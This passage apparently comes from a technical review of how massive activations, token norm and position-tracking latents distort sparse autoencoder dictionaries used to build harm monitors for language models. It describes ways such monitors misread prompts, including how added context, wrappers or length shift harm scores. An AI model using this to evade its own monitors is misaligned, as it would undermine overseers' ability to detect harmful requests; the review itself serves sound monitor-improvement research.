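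Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much massive activations harm sparse autoencoders in ten models. They first found the principal component, the single direction along which activations vary most. It accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers, mostly because of massive activations. They then trained one set of dictionaries in the usual way and another with a bypass, which subtracts this component from the input activations and adds it back to the output.

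The bypass reduced the error outside the main direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. So the outlier did take capacity away from the rest of the activation, but not much in most models. On tokens with massive activations, the standard dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B (an open research model) and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the main one. The bypass also reduced the error on ordinary tokens, which accounted for about 84% of the improvement in GPT-2.

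The outlier does more harm to the error score. If w is the share of the variance along the main direction, and the dictionary rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

error outside the main direction ≈ total error / (1 − w)

Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction. The unexplained fraction was about 890 times larger outside the main direction than in total. Delisle and Tan used texts of at most 128 tokens, so a first-token outlier weighs more than it would in longer texts.

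Better reconstruction did not produce better classifiers, however. Delisle and Tan fitted linear probes to 20 latents, averaged over up to 64 tokens, on four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. The bypass changed average accuracy across the tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. This is the closest of these experiments to a latent-based monitor, although none of the tasks involved harmful intent. It suggests that such a monitor can work reasonably well on a dictionary trained with the outlier included. One reason may be that Delisle and Tan chose latents by how informative each was about the label, which would tend to exclude latents that only reconstruct the spike.

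### Dropping tokens by position

The simplest fix is to leave the BOS token's activation, or the first few activations, out of the dictionary's training data. The model still receives the BOS token, so its other activations don't change. In the example above, this removes the whole 61%. Dropping BOS loses no information about the request, because its activation is the same for every prompt. In a model without BOS, the fix drops the first ordinary token, whose activation is usually a poor source of content because of the spike.

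Excluding positions works only if all the outliers are in known places. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position cut the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% after the same exclusion, so that model must have outliers at other positions. Delimiters such as full stops and newlines are plausible candidates, given where massive activations are known to form.

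Chat templates can extend the problem beyond one token. Lieberum and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, adding the template's user-turn prefix before each document and its model-turn prefix at the end. They excluded the user-turn prefix from training because its tokens were the same in every document and their activations had much larger norms. Dropping only BOS would have kept some of these tokens.

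### Dropping tokens by norm

A norm cutoff removes outliers at any token position. If the median norm were 50 and the cutoff were ten times the median, the dictionary would train only on activations with norms of 500 or less.

The exact cutoff may matter little. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on released dictionaries for Qwen models, and each removed about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers they tested. Very few tokens can therefore have had norms between 5 and 20 times the median in those layers.

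That gap could close in other architectures. In the hybrid models that Su and colleagues trained, some layers between two full attention layers kept only 7% to 27% of the peak activation. In those layers, an outlier with 14 times the usual norm would shrink to less than four times the usual norm, which is below all three cutoffs. A norm cutoff can also remove a token that a monitor needs, such as a full stop at the end of a prompt.

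### One scale factor for the whole dataset

Lieberum and colleagues also divided every activation by a single number s, chosen so that the average squared norm became 1. Raw norms differ by orders of magnitude between layers, and this scaling let them use the same training settings for every layer. After training, they adjusted the weights so that users can feed in raw activations. For a JumpReLU dictionary, this means multiplying the biases and thresholds by s.

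Scaling all activations by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between any two tokens' norms. In the example, the outlier still accounts for 61% of the squared norm after scaling, so scaling protects a dictionary only when the developers have already dropped the outliers.

Scaling can even create a problem if the average includes the outlier. The root mean square of the norms in the example is 80, so after division an ordinary token has a norm of 0.62 and a squared norm of 0.39 instead of 1. The squared error on ordinary tokens shrinks in the same proportion, but the penalty for active latents doesn't change. Relative to the error, the penalty is therefore about 2.6 times as large as intended, and the dictionary will use fewer latents on the tokens that carry the content. Dividing by the mean norm avoids most of this, because the mean norm in the example is 51.9, close to an ordinary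 token's norm of 50.

### Unit norm for each token

Gao and colleagues normalized each token's activation separately by subtracting the mean of its entries and then dividing by the norm of the result. All tokens then count equally, and the outlier's share of the total squared norm in the example falls from 61% to 0.1%.

Normalizing the activations also makes the error score less misleading. When Delisle and Tan evaluated OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries on raw activations, the error outside the main direction was 10.9 times the total error. On normalized activations, the ratio was 1.03.

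If a dictionary's inputs are scaled to unit norm, a monitor built on it can't use the norm. This may be a small loss, since Sadhu and colleagues found that the norm alone did little better than chance at detecting rule violations. Scaling also makes the part of the first token's activation that carries its content very small. If the activation has norm 2,000 and that part has norm 50, then after scaling the part has norm 0.025 and contributes less than a thousandth of the squared norm. Learning it would reduce the dictionary's reconstruction error by almost nothing, which is consistent with the damage to first-token predictions that Gao and colleagues observed.

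Two 2026 papers use alternatives to dividing each token's activation by its own norm before encoding. *Size Doesn't Matter*, on dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, changes the encoder's score instead of its input. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* scales each dimension separately, with a formula that subtracts a mean vector and divides by a vector of standard deviations. If only the first of 1,024 tokens has a spike in some dimension and the others stay near zero, the standard deviation there is about 1/32 of the spike, so the scaled spike is about 32 whatever its original size. With three such dimensions out of 4,096 and ordinary values elsewhere, the first token would have a norm of about 85 and other tokens about 64. However, this scaling also shrinks ordinary tokens' values in those three dimensions almost to zero.

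Delisle and Tan tested a related method, whitening, which rescales activations along their principal components. On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside the main direction by 39.4%, compared with 37.6% for the bypass with the same number of coefficients. But whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times that of a standard dictionary. This is a serious drawback for anyone putting the reconstruction back into the model, but probably a minor one for a monitor that only reads the latents.

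### Running a dictionary on tokens it never saw

A dictionary still produces latents for tokens that its developers excluded, and nothing in its output shows that those latents are unreliable. If the inputs aren't normalized, a large activation norm can make a latent active even when the activation barely aligns with the latent's encoder direction. For example, ignoring biases, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 5 and an encoder direction of length 1 becomes active at a cosine above 0.1 when the activation's norm is 50, but at a cosine above only 0.0025 when the norm is 2,000.

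In 4,096 dimensions, about 44% of random directions have a cosine above 0.0025 with any given vector, and practically none have one above 0.1. A dictionary of 131,000 latents could therefore have more than 50,000 active at the excluded token. This is only a rough guide because real encoder directions are not random. TopK would limit the number of active latents but not their values. Tillman and Mossing removed that limit when they replaced TopK with JumpReLU for monitoring.

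Pooling these latents over the prompt causes the same problems as pooling raw scores that include the first token. To avoid this, the monitor should apply the same exclusions that were used to train the dictionary, so a released dictionary should come with its list of excluded tokens or its norm cutoff.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, provide the nearest measurement. They worked with chat versions of Llama and Qwen2.5 models, whose templates use special tokens to mark the turns of a conversation. They compared dictionaries trained on ordinary web and book text, on chat data joined into blocks of 2,048 tokens, and on whole conversations one at a time. They report squared error as a base-2 logarithm. Converted back, the errors on special tokens in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

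| Training data | Squared error on special tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 36.7 |
| Chat data in blocks | 2.8 |
| Whole conversations | 1.6 |

The dictionary trained on ordinary text, which probably contained few or none of these markers, had 23 times the error of the best one. Most of the improvement came from switching to chat data, although Li and colleagues emphasize keeping conversations whole. Keeping them whole mattered more in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it cut the error on special tokens to about a sixth with the length limit held at 2,048 tokens.

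Li and colleagues train on the special tokens instead of excluding them. Training on them makes sense for a monitor that reads a template marker at the end of the prompt, but much less sense for markers that come before the request. Lieberum and colleagues' recipe for chat models follows this division by dropping the opening of the user's turn and keeping the opening of the model's turn.

Ordinary tokens in a chat are a milder case. Lieberum and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to responses from the chat version. The model's loss rose only slightly, and almost as little as with dictionaries trained on the chat version, but reconstruction error was higher with the base dictionaries.

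### Dictionary suites of 2025 and 2026

Newer dictionaries still use some of these fixes, but no single combination has become standard. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They divide activations by one scale factor and mask special tokens in evaluation. They describe only how their training differs from that of the first Gemma Scope and mention no change to the excluded tokens, so they presumably drop BOS in training as well. Google DeepMind (2025) presents the suite as a tool for studying jailbreaks and gaps between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state.

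The Gemma recipe would not transfer to Qwen models, which add no BOS token by default, so dropping special tokens leaves the spike at the first ordinary token. Alibaba Cloud offers dictionaries for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 called Qwen-Scope. According to Delisle and Tan, Qwen-Scope's developers removed activations with extreme norms from training but did not specify the cutoff, so a monitor's developer has to choose one.

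Other dictionaries for Qwen models use a common scale factor. The model card of *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* describes dictionaries for all 64 layers, each with a factor based on the mean norm. *REINS SAE*, a set that includes Qwen3.5-4B-Base, uses the root mean square over the whole dataset, which is more sensitive to outliers than the mean norm. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers Qwen3 models, lists neither a scale factor nor a norm cutoff among its hyperparameters.

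Papers on other models vary just as much in how they handle the first token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) divides Llama-3.1-8B activations by their mean norm and uses texts of 4,096 tokens, a length that alone limits the first token's share of the data. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains on raw Pythia-70M activations from every position in 128-token texts, a combination that gives a first-token outlier the most weight.

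Delisle and Tan's comparison of released dictionaries shows how much these choices affect the reported scores. For each suite they divided the error outside the main direction by the total error, so a ratio near 1 means that the total is a fair guide:

| Released dictionaries | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries | 1.02 to 1.05 |

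Removing the extreme norms lowered Qwen-Scope's ratios from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. Running Qwen-Scope on all tokens is therefore very misleading about its quality, and a filter like the developers' largely corrects this. Gemma Scope 2's ratio of 2.1 means that about half of the variance lies along one direction. This suggests that a recipe that worked well for Gemma 2 leaves a stronger dominant direction in Gemma 3.

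The same caution applies to *REINS SAE*, a dictionary intended for safety work. It was trained on 350 million tokens, 50 million of them from two safety datasets, and its model card gives an average normalized error of 10.98% for Qwen3.5-4B-Base. If that figure includes tokens with massive activations, the error on the content of a request could be much higher. Before building a monitor on the latents, a developer could check this by recomputing the error without those tokens.

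## Cosine-scored sparse autoencoders and token norm

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, change the score that decides which latents become active, whereas dropping tokens and scaling inputs change the activations that a dictionary trains on. A standard encoder scores each latent with a dot product, which grows with the activation's norm. They found that most latents in a standard dictionary for Qwen3-8B were active mainly on high-norm tokens. Removing most of the norm from the score made single latents much better at recognizing languages, professions and topics. They did not test on harmful content, so any benefit to a safety monitor is an inference.

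### How one token crowds out others under BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened TopK's limit of k latents per token because some tokens need more latents than others. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest latent values across a training batch of n tokens, whichever tokens they belong to.

Take a batch of three tokens and a dictionary of three latents, with k = 1, so that BatchTopK keeps three values. Each cell shows the cosine between the activation and the latent's encoder direction, then the dot product, ignoring biases:

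| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (norm 50) | 0.60 → 30 | 0.40 → 20 | 0.05 → 2.5 |
| B (norm 50) | 0.02 → 1 | 0.10 → 5 | 0.50 → 25 |
| C (norm 2,000) | 0.03 → 60 | 0.02 → 40 | 0.04 → 80 |

Token C gets all three places, although none of its cosines exceeds 0.04, so A and B have no active latents. Ranking by cosine would instead keep latents 1 and 2 for A and latent 3 for B. Naihin and Stambler argue that the skewed selection also distorts what the dictionary learns, because a latent that is rarely selected gets little training signal.

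Tokens compete with one another only during training. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. This threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest value that BatchTopK kept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the same practice. A monitor's reading of one prompt therefore doesn't depend on the other prompts in the batch, but the threshold doesn't correct for token norm.

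A large norm does not always cause crowding. When Bussmann and colleagues counted active latents per token, BOS tokens had among the fewest, even though their norms are usually very large. The BOS activation is a constant vector, so one latent is enough to reconstruct it, and each unneeded latent would add a large error that training can remove. A large norm also makes negative scores more negative, which keeps those latents off.

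### A score with an adjustable exponent

Naihin and Stambler's score for latent i is

sᵢ = g · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, wᵢ) + eᵢ

Here x is the activation minus the decoder's constant vector, wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction and eᵢ is its bias. Training sets the scale g and the exponent a. With a = 0 the score depends only on direction, and with a = 1 it is an ordinary dot product, up to the scale g. In the per-latent version, each latent has its own scale gᵢ and its own exponent, the sum of a shared base and an individual offset:

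sᵢ = gᵢ · ‖x‖^(a₀ + δᵢ) · cos(x, wᵢ) + eᵢ

The shared base prevents a few latents from displacing the rest. When every exponent was free, the exponents of a few latents rose early, and those latents displaced others until 83% of the latents in a layer 27 dictionary had died (stopped being active on any token).

Pure cosine also failed, because cosines are at most 1 and the decoder has to rebuild vectors with norms in the tens or hundreds. In an early test, 97% of latents died. The exponent keeps some of the norm for reconstruction. In the main experiment, a was 0.258 after training, so a token with 40 times the usual norm scores 2.6 times as high at the same angle, instead of 40 times. In the example above, C's best score would then be about 0.28 (with g = 1), well below the 1.10 for A's second latent.

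### Results at equal reconstruction

In the main experiment, Naihin and Stambler trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with k = 80, on activations from layer 18 of the base version of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The baseline was a standard BatchTopK dictionary with the same training settings. To test how well latents match human concepts, they used eight classification datasets from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). For each class, the test averages every latent's value over a text's tokens, selects the latent whose average differs most between the classes, and fits a classifier to that latent alone.

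| Measure | Standard | Shared exponent | Exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 77.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy with one latent | 66.7% | 80.8% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy with five latents | 78.9% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| Latents a language model could explain | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Exponent after training | 1 (fixed) | 0.258 | 0.076 on average |

The gain of 14.6 percentage points in one-latent accuracy, averaged over three training runs, is far larger than the noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, re-ran this test on a fixed dictionary with different random seeds and concluded that differences below 3.5 points between single runs are unreliable. The baseline is also not unusually weak, as a standard dictionary for the same model scored 66.9% in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

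The gain varied greatly by task. Accuracy rose from 64% to 99% for identifying languages and from 52% to 81% for programming languages, but only from 71.2% to 71.5% for product categories. Without the two language tasks, the average gain was 9.1 points. Individual latents were no easier to explain, so the improvement is in how well the best latent matches a given concept.

### How many latents detect norm

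Naihin and Stambler matched latents in the standard dictionary with latents in the per-latent cosine dictionary when they were active on similar tokens and had similar decoder directions. The standard dictionary had 64,450 latents in use, and 8,661 of them had a match. Naihin and Stambler describe the other 55,789, or 87%, as norm-conditioned. The quarter of tokens with the largest norms accounted for 86% of these latents' activations, compared with about 25% if activation did not depend on norm.

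This count is probably too high. The cosine dictionary also had about 55,000 unmatched latents, so a latent without a counterpart isn't necessarily a norm detector. The 86% is for the whole group, and some of its latents may respond to content that happens to occur on high-norm tokens. Even in the cosine dictionary, 57% of the unmatched latents' activations fell on the top quarter.

The tokens involved may well include first tokens. The unmatched standard latents activated on tokens with an average norm of 9,689, which is 48 times that of a sampled token and in the range of massive activations. Layer 18 is among the Qwen3-8B layers where the spike persists. Delisle and Tan's norm cutoffs also removed 0.8% of Qwen activations, or about one token in 128, and their texts were at most 128 tokens long. Naihin and Stambler don't break down their results by position, so the link to first tokens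 is an inference.

They also report that reconstruction failed on the top quarter of tokens, where the standard dictionary's output had 9.5 times the norm of its input. Its squared error there was about 185 times the variance within that quarter, yet the dictionary explained 77% of the variance overall. If both figures came from the same tokens, the total variance would be at least 200 times the variance within the top quarter, so a quarter of all tokens would have almost identical activations. That is implausible, so the two figures probably come from different samples or ways of averaging. The direction of the failure is more credible than its size, since a second standard dictionary showed the same pattern.

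### Why reweighting the loss barely helped

High-norm tokens also dominate the squared error, which could explain the result without any crowding. To test this, Naihin and Stambler kept the dot product but divided each token's loss by its norm or by its squared norm. One-latent accuracy rose from 53.0% to 53.2% and 53.6%, respectively, while the cosine dictionary reached 64.8%. Reweighting the loss changes how strongly each token affects training, but high-norm tokens still have the largest scores and crowd out other tokens.

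Another experiment left the trained weights alone and changed only the score used to read them. These dictionaries had 50 million tokens of training:

| Dictionary trained with | Read with | Accuracy with one latent | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Dot product | 69.4% | 70.9% |
| Dot product | Cosine score | 76.3% | 59.9% |
| Cosine score | Cosine score | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Cosine score | Dot product | 69.8% | 61.2% |

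Accuracy depended almost entirely on the score used for reading. This is hard to reconcile with Naihin and Stambler's claim that about 87% of the gain comes from concepts the standard dictionary never learned. If the standard weights reach 76.3% with a different score, they must already contain most of the useful directions. This helps a monitor, which reads only the latents and can tolerate worse reconstruction. A developer could try rescoring a released dictionary before training a new one. The threshold would need checking, though, because the number of active latents per token rose from 80 to 500 in another test of the same idea.

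The averaging step in the benchmark may explain part of the gain. Karvonen and colleagues leave out only special tokens, so in Qwen models the first token's spike stays in the average. A latent with very large values on that token can then differ between classes by chance, and the test may select it. In Gemma 2 2B, which has a BOS token to leave out, the gain was only 3.4 points, compared with averages of 5.3, 11.7 and 9.2 points in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Naihin and Stambler attribute Gemma's smaller gain to its shorter vectors. Repeating the Qwen test without first tokens would distinguish between the two explanations.

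Results for other selection rules also fit the averaging explanation. The conference abstract of *Size Doesn't Matter* attributes the crowding to BatchTopK, while the full paper attributes it to the dot product. With ordinary TopK, the norm multiplies all of a token's scores equally, so, apart from biases, it can't affect which latents are selected. Cosine scoring still raised accuracy with TopK from 73.1% to 80.2%. The norm still scales the latents' values, and therefore their averages. But 92% of the latents in the standard TopK dictionary were dead, compared with 6% in the cosine one, so this comparison is a poor test of the norm alone.

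The accuracies are comparable only within each experiment. In three experiments with 50 million tokens and apparently identical settings, the standard BatchTopK dictionary scored 53.0%, 69.4% and 73.1%. The cosine dictionary scored 7 to 12 percentage points higher each time.

### Where cosine scoring gave no advantage

The per-latent version did worse than the standard dictionary only on sentiment, scoring 88.0% against 91.5%. Naihin and Stambler suggest that magnitude carries information about sentiment. Their other variants support this, since a dictionary whose latents contained no norm information scored 79.5%, and the one with the shared exponent scored 92.4%. Some dependence on norm seems to help, though a full dot product isn't necessary. The evidence is weak because these are single runs and the 3.5-point gap is exactly Chanin's limit for an average over several datasets.

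The advantage also disappeared in the deep layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B. These models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling it. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the mean carries norm information into the next block, but they didn't test this.

Several cases that matter for monitors remain open. The experiments included no dictionaries trained on chat models or on models above 8 billion parameters. They also provide no comparison for JumpReLU dictionaries, the type in Gemma Scope, because it wasn't possible to get those to the same number of active latents.

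### Does the model discard magnitude?

The argument for cosine scoring is that RMSNorm removes an activation's norm from the input to every block, so a dictionary that responds to the norm encodes information the model doesn't use.

Normalization removes the norm from each block's input, but the residual stream keeps its norm in the update rule that Sun and colleagues give. The norm therefore determines how far each block can turn the activation. If a block adds a perpendicular vector of norm 10, an activation of norm 50 turns by about 11 degrees, and one of norm 2,000 by about 0.3 degrees. The norm thus affects the computation indirectly, by changing the directions that later blocks receive.

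Naihin and Stambler measured how much this matters by swapping either the directions or the norms of activations between random pairs of tokens. At the same layer, swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms. But most random pairs have similar norms, so this comparison understates the norm's effect. When they multiplied the norm by factors from 0.5 to 5, replacing the direction with a random one had only 2.2 times the effect of rescaling at layer 9, 3.5 times at layer 18 and 11.6 times at layer 27. Direction matters more, especially in later layers, but the norm still has a considerable effect in earlier ones.

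LayerNorm also removes a vector's overall scale, so the same argument predicts an advantage in the deep layers of Pythia and Falcon, where there was none.

The learned exponents are weaker evidence than they seem that training favors direction. Naihin and Stambler cite as evidence that no latent's exponent exceeded 0.5, but all exponents started at 0. At layer 27, their average rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. Naihin and Stambler leave a comparison of different starting values to future work.

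Ignoring the norm also has a drawback that these experiments don't measure. Suppose an activation of norm 50 has a component of size 10 along a harm-related direction. The dot product is 10 and the cosine is 0.2. If unrelated content raises the norm to 100, the dot product is still 10, but the cosine falls to 0.1. With the exponent of 0.258, the score falls by 40%. A cosine-scored latent could therefore miss a harmful request at a token that carries a lot of other information. Like normalization, cosine scoring still gives a high score to any latent whose direction is close to that of the first token's activation.

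### Sampled-SAE and the candidate pool

In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) address crowding by restricting which latents BatchTopK can select. They call the problem an "activation lottery", in which rare latents with very large values displace more informative ones. Their method, Sampled-SAE, scores each latent once for the whole batch, keeps the k × ℓ highest-scoring latents as a candidate pool, and applies BatchTopK within that pool. At ℓ = 1, only k latents can be active anywhere in the batch, and a large enough ℓ gives ordinary BatchTopK.

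They trained dictionaries on one layer of Pythia-160M with 25 million tokens. The best pool used ℓ = 5 and ranked latents by the norm of their values across the batch:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Sampled-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one latent | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| Accuracy with two latents | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy with five latents | 80.2% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy with ten latents | 87.6% | 85.6% |
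| Variance left unexplained | 2.5% | 4.7% |

The gains are smaller and less consistent than with cosine scoring, and reconstruction gets worse. Oozeer and colleagues also found that dictionaries trained with different random seeds were less similar to one another. They planned to check the lottery directly on synthetic data with known features, but Sampled-SAE didn't train properly on that data.

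The ranking rule also doesn't do what they intend. They write that a latent with value 10 on half the tokens outranks one with value 100 on 5% of them. Over 100 tokens, the sums of squares are 5,000 and 50,000, so the rare latent ranks higher. A high-norm token similarly skews the ranking because its inflated values dominate every latent's total. In the three-token example, a pool of two latents would be latents 1 and 3, the two with the highest values on C. C would take two of the three places, A would take one and B none. The pool helps only by capping the number of latents that one token can activate.

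Cosine scoring is therefore the more direct remedy for crowding by a high-norm first token, because it reduces the inflated values, whereas Sampled-SAE mainly changes which latents the dictionary uses. With norm-based ranking, two to three times as many latents were active on more than 10% of tokens. Earlier work cited by Oozeer and colleagues found that some latents active this often represent position in the context.

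## Latents that track position instead of content

Most dictionaries contain some "dense" latents, which are active on a large share of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that some of these latents track a token's distance from the start of the text, while others track its distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence. They studied the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer, and counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. A monitor that uses a latent that tracks position can respond to a prompt's length or layout even if its developers excluded the first token.

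To find these latents, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and projected every activation onto each dense latent's decoder direction. They then measured how the projection correlated with the number of tokens since the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values. A latent counted as position-tracking if the correlation was above 0.4 in absolute value. This is a loose cutoff, since at 0.4 the distance accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks.

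They used the projection because a direction may encode position even where the latent is below its threshold and therefore zero. A monitor reads the latent's value, which could depend on position more or less strongly than these correlations suggest.

Latents that track sentences and paragraphs were common before layer 10 of the model's 26 layers. Latents that track the distance from the start of the text appeared throughout, including in the middle layers that monitors often read. One paragraph latent in layer 5 did not respond to newlines that the researchers had inserted for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. Adding blank lines to a prompt may therefore fail to reveal that a monitor depends on paragraph structure.

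### Real features can still be poor evidence of harm

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents are accidents of dictionary training. They trained a dictionary on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary latents had no such effect. The result held for two dictionary sizes, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

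This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the residual stream, but weaker evidence about position latents, because sentence and paragraph latents are rare by layer 25. The researchers tested whether some other kinds of dense latent affect the model's output, but for position latents they report only correlations and examples. Their argument that the model uses position is still plausible, because the model must track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop.

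Even if the model uses these latents, they may be useless for recognizing harm, because position can help predict the next word without indicating whether a request is dangerous. A position feature that the model uses is a bigger problem for a monitor than an artifact of training the dictionary, because a new dictionary for the same model will probably contain it too.

A simple calculation shows how such a latent lets length into a monitor. Dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so suppose that one latent has the value 0.01t at token t and its partner has the value 1 − 0.01t. Neither responds to content. For a benign prompt of 20 tokens and a harmful one of 80, a monitor would read:

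| Reading | Rising latent, benign | Rising latent, harmful | Falling latent, benign | Falling latent, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Max | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.105 | 0.405 | 0.895 | 0.595 |

All of these values separate the two prompts except the falling latent's maximum. Excluding the first token changes them by at most 0.01. A method that ranks latents by how much their averages differ between the classes, like the one Tillman and Mossing used, could select either latent. No study has measured how often this happens in a harm classifier.

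### Position latents at the input of GPT-2

Position latents are easiest to study at the input to GPT-2 small's first block, where each activation is just the token's embedding plus its position vector. Researchers can therefore run a dictionary on every combination of the two. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents trained on texts of 128 tokens, only about 50 latents responded mainly to position. Each was active over a range of neighbouring positions, because neighbouring positions have similar vectors.

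On texts longer than 128 tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction error was larger than the error from guessing a random vector of similar norm. Latents for early positions became active again at late ones, and latents for content became unreliable. For example, a latent that should respond to arrows such as "->" was also active on the fragment "leep" late in a text. A monitor built on this dictionary could therefore detect content that a long prompt doesn't contain.

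Position also affects the latents in GPT-2's later layers. Across 1,024 positions, the average latent value rises and falls in about two waves in most layers. The waves disappear when researchers zero or shuffle the position vectors, so those vectors must be the cause.

The failure beyond the training length probably matters less for current models, because most of them use rotary encoding, and dictionaries for Pythia, which also uses it, don't seem to fail in the same way. Rotary encoding doesn't prevent position latents, though, since Gemma 2 uses it and still has them.

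### First-token latents and the prefix test

A latent can also appear to represent content because that content usually comes first. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, while looking for latents that represent nouns, verbs, pronouns and other word classes. They used a dictionary of 131,072 latents for layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and English texts in which every word has a grammatical label.

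For each of 17 word classes, they trained a linear classifier on the latents. They then selected latents in order of decreasing positive weight until at least one was active on 95% of the words in that class. This gave 498 latents in total. They checked the selection on short artificial sentences such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk", assigning a word to a class if any of that class's latents was active on it. This assigned 94% of the correct classes, but only 19% of the classes assigned were correct.

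Some of these errors came from latents that responded to the first token. Every artificial sentence began with a pronoun (the labels count the "there" in "There is" as one), so being a pronoun and being first always went together. The full stops in AdvBench were a confounder for the same reason.

To separate the two explanations, Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of each sentence, as in "1. I saw the cute cat". The latents that had been active on "I" were now active on "1" instead, so they can't have been tracking pronouns. The researchers illustrate this with one sentence pattern and report the same behaviour in every case they tested. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they moved the word themselves.

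The test doesn't show why the first token activates these latents. In Llama models, almost any first token develops a massive activation, so the cause could be its large norm or its nearly constant direction. But Bondielli and colleagues don't say whether a BOS token came before the sentence. If one did, the massive activation was probably on BOS, and the latents responded to the token after it. Running the test with and without BOS would help distinguish these explanations.

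A short prefix is also a poor test for gradual position effects. Adding "1." moves the rest of the sentence by only about two tokens, which would change the rising latent in the calculation above by 0.02. A monitor could pass this test and still depend heavily on length. The prefix also turns the sentence into a list item, so a change in a monitor's score could come from the new format. Trying several prefixes of different kinds and lengths would help separate the effects of format and position.

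Other experiments test whether a latent responds to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took latents that seemed to represent reasoning, found the tokens that activated them most, and inserted those tokens into text without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. A latent for harmful intent could likewise respond to isolated words such as "explosive". The word-insertion test would detect this, but it wouldn't detect a latent that responds to the first position whatever the word, so a developer also needs to test for position.

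### Adding text around a request

The closest evidence on harm classifiers comes from Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*. They changed 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context, wrapping the request in a different format, or making small edits to punctuation and wording. They then compared the latents at the same token of the original request before and after each change. In all 27 dictionaries they tested from eight language models, added context and wrappers caused larger consistent changes than the small edits did.

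They then trained linear probes on the latents to recognize harmful prompts, using 1,800 prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix. With the probes fixed, they added context and wrappers or made edits as before, and picked out the latents that changed strongly and in the same direction across most variants of a prompt. They compared each of these with a latent to which the probe gave a weight of similar size:

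| Model | Average effect on the score, consistently changing latents | Average effect, latents of similar weight | Share of the total effect from at most 20 consistently changing latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.240 | 0.022 | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.370 | 0.022 | 56.2% |

A few latents account for about half of how much a harm score changes when a request is presented differently. The probe's weights alone would not identify these latents, since others with similar weights had less than a tenth of the effect.

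Position is probably one of several causes of Mei and Ma's result. Because of the causal mask, added text can affect a token only if it comes before that token, which also moves the token to a later position. But the added text has its own content and formatting, and Mei and Ma did not vary position separately. Their result measures how sensitive a harm classifier is to context and format, and the role of position latents is still an inference.

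### Which token to use in an ablation test

A developer might try to weed out misleading latents by checking which ones affect the model's output. The usual method is ablation, which removes a latent's contribution from the activation and measures how much the model's prediction of the next token changes. If the latent has value a and decoder direction d, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − a · d

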